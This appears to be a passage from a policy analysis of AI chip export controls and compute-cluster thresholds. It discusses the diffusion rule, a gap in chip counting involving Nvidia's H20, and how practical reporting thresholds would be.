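The failures of the 1990s are a serious argument against cluster thresholds, but the hardware has changed since then. People built those clusters from desktop computers, which many companies made by the million and sold through dealers everywhere. Goodman and colleagues treated these features as signs that a product could not be controlled. AI accelerators also sell in the millions and are easy to carry, which makes them harder to control than a 1980s supercomputer. But they are much easier to control than a personal computer because they cost tens of thousands of dollars each, come from a handful of designers, and depend heavily on one manufacturer, TSMC.

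Cluster rules depend on chip rules because a government can add up a cluster's chips only if it knows which chips to count and who received them. The diffusion rule combined the two by adding up the TPP of chips in the upper control class, 3A090.a. BIS also asked exporters of some less powerful chips to state whether the chips would go into a cluster and how large the completed cluster would be.

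The combination still had a gap, because chips below the chip thresholds did not count towards a country's allocation. Nvidia's H20 is just below them, so a country could have bought 333,000 H20s, with as much total TPP as its entire allocation, without using any of the allocation. Regulators could close this gap by setting a lower threshold for counting a chip than for requiring a licence. It might also be worth counting total memory bandwidth separately, since H20s are much better at generating text than one would expect from their TPP.

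More counting also means more paperwork and disputes. When BIS abandoned the diffusion rule, it argued that the rule would have burdened American companies with new requirements and harmed relations with dozens of countries. That objection is stronger against purchase limits than against reporting requirements, because a reporting threshold like the order's would affect only a few dozen or a few hundred owners, depending on the number format, and would not stop any of them from building.

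A reporting threshold near 10^20 FLOP/s in dense FP16 is practical with power data and sales records, even if some operators split their sites. A threshold near 16 H100s would need reliable records for almost every powerful accelerator, including those already sold. The draft treaty would need working chip tracking first, because one missing server could contain an entire cluster by its definition.
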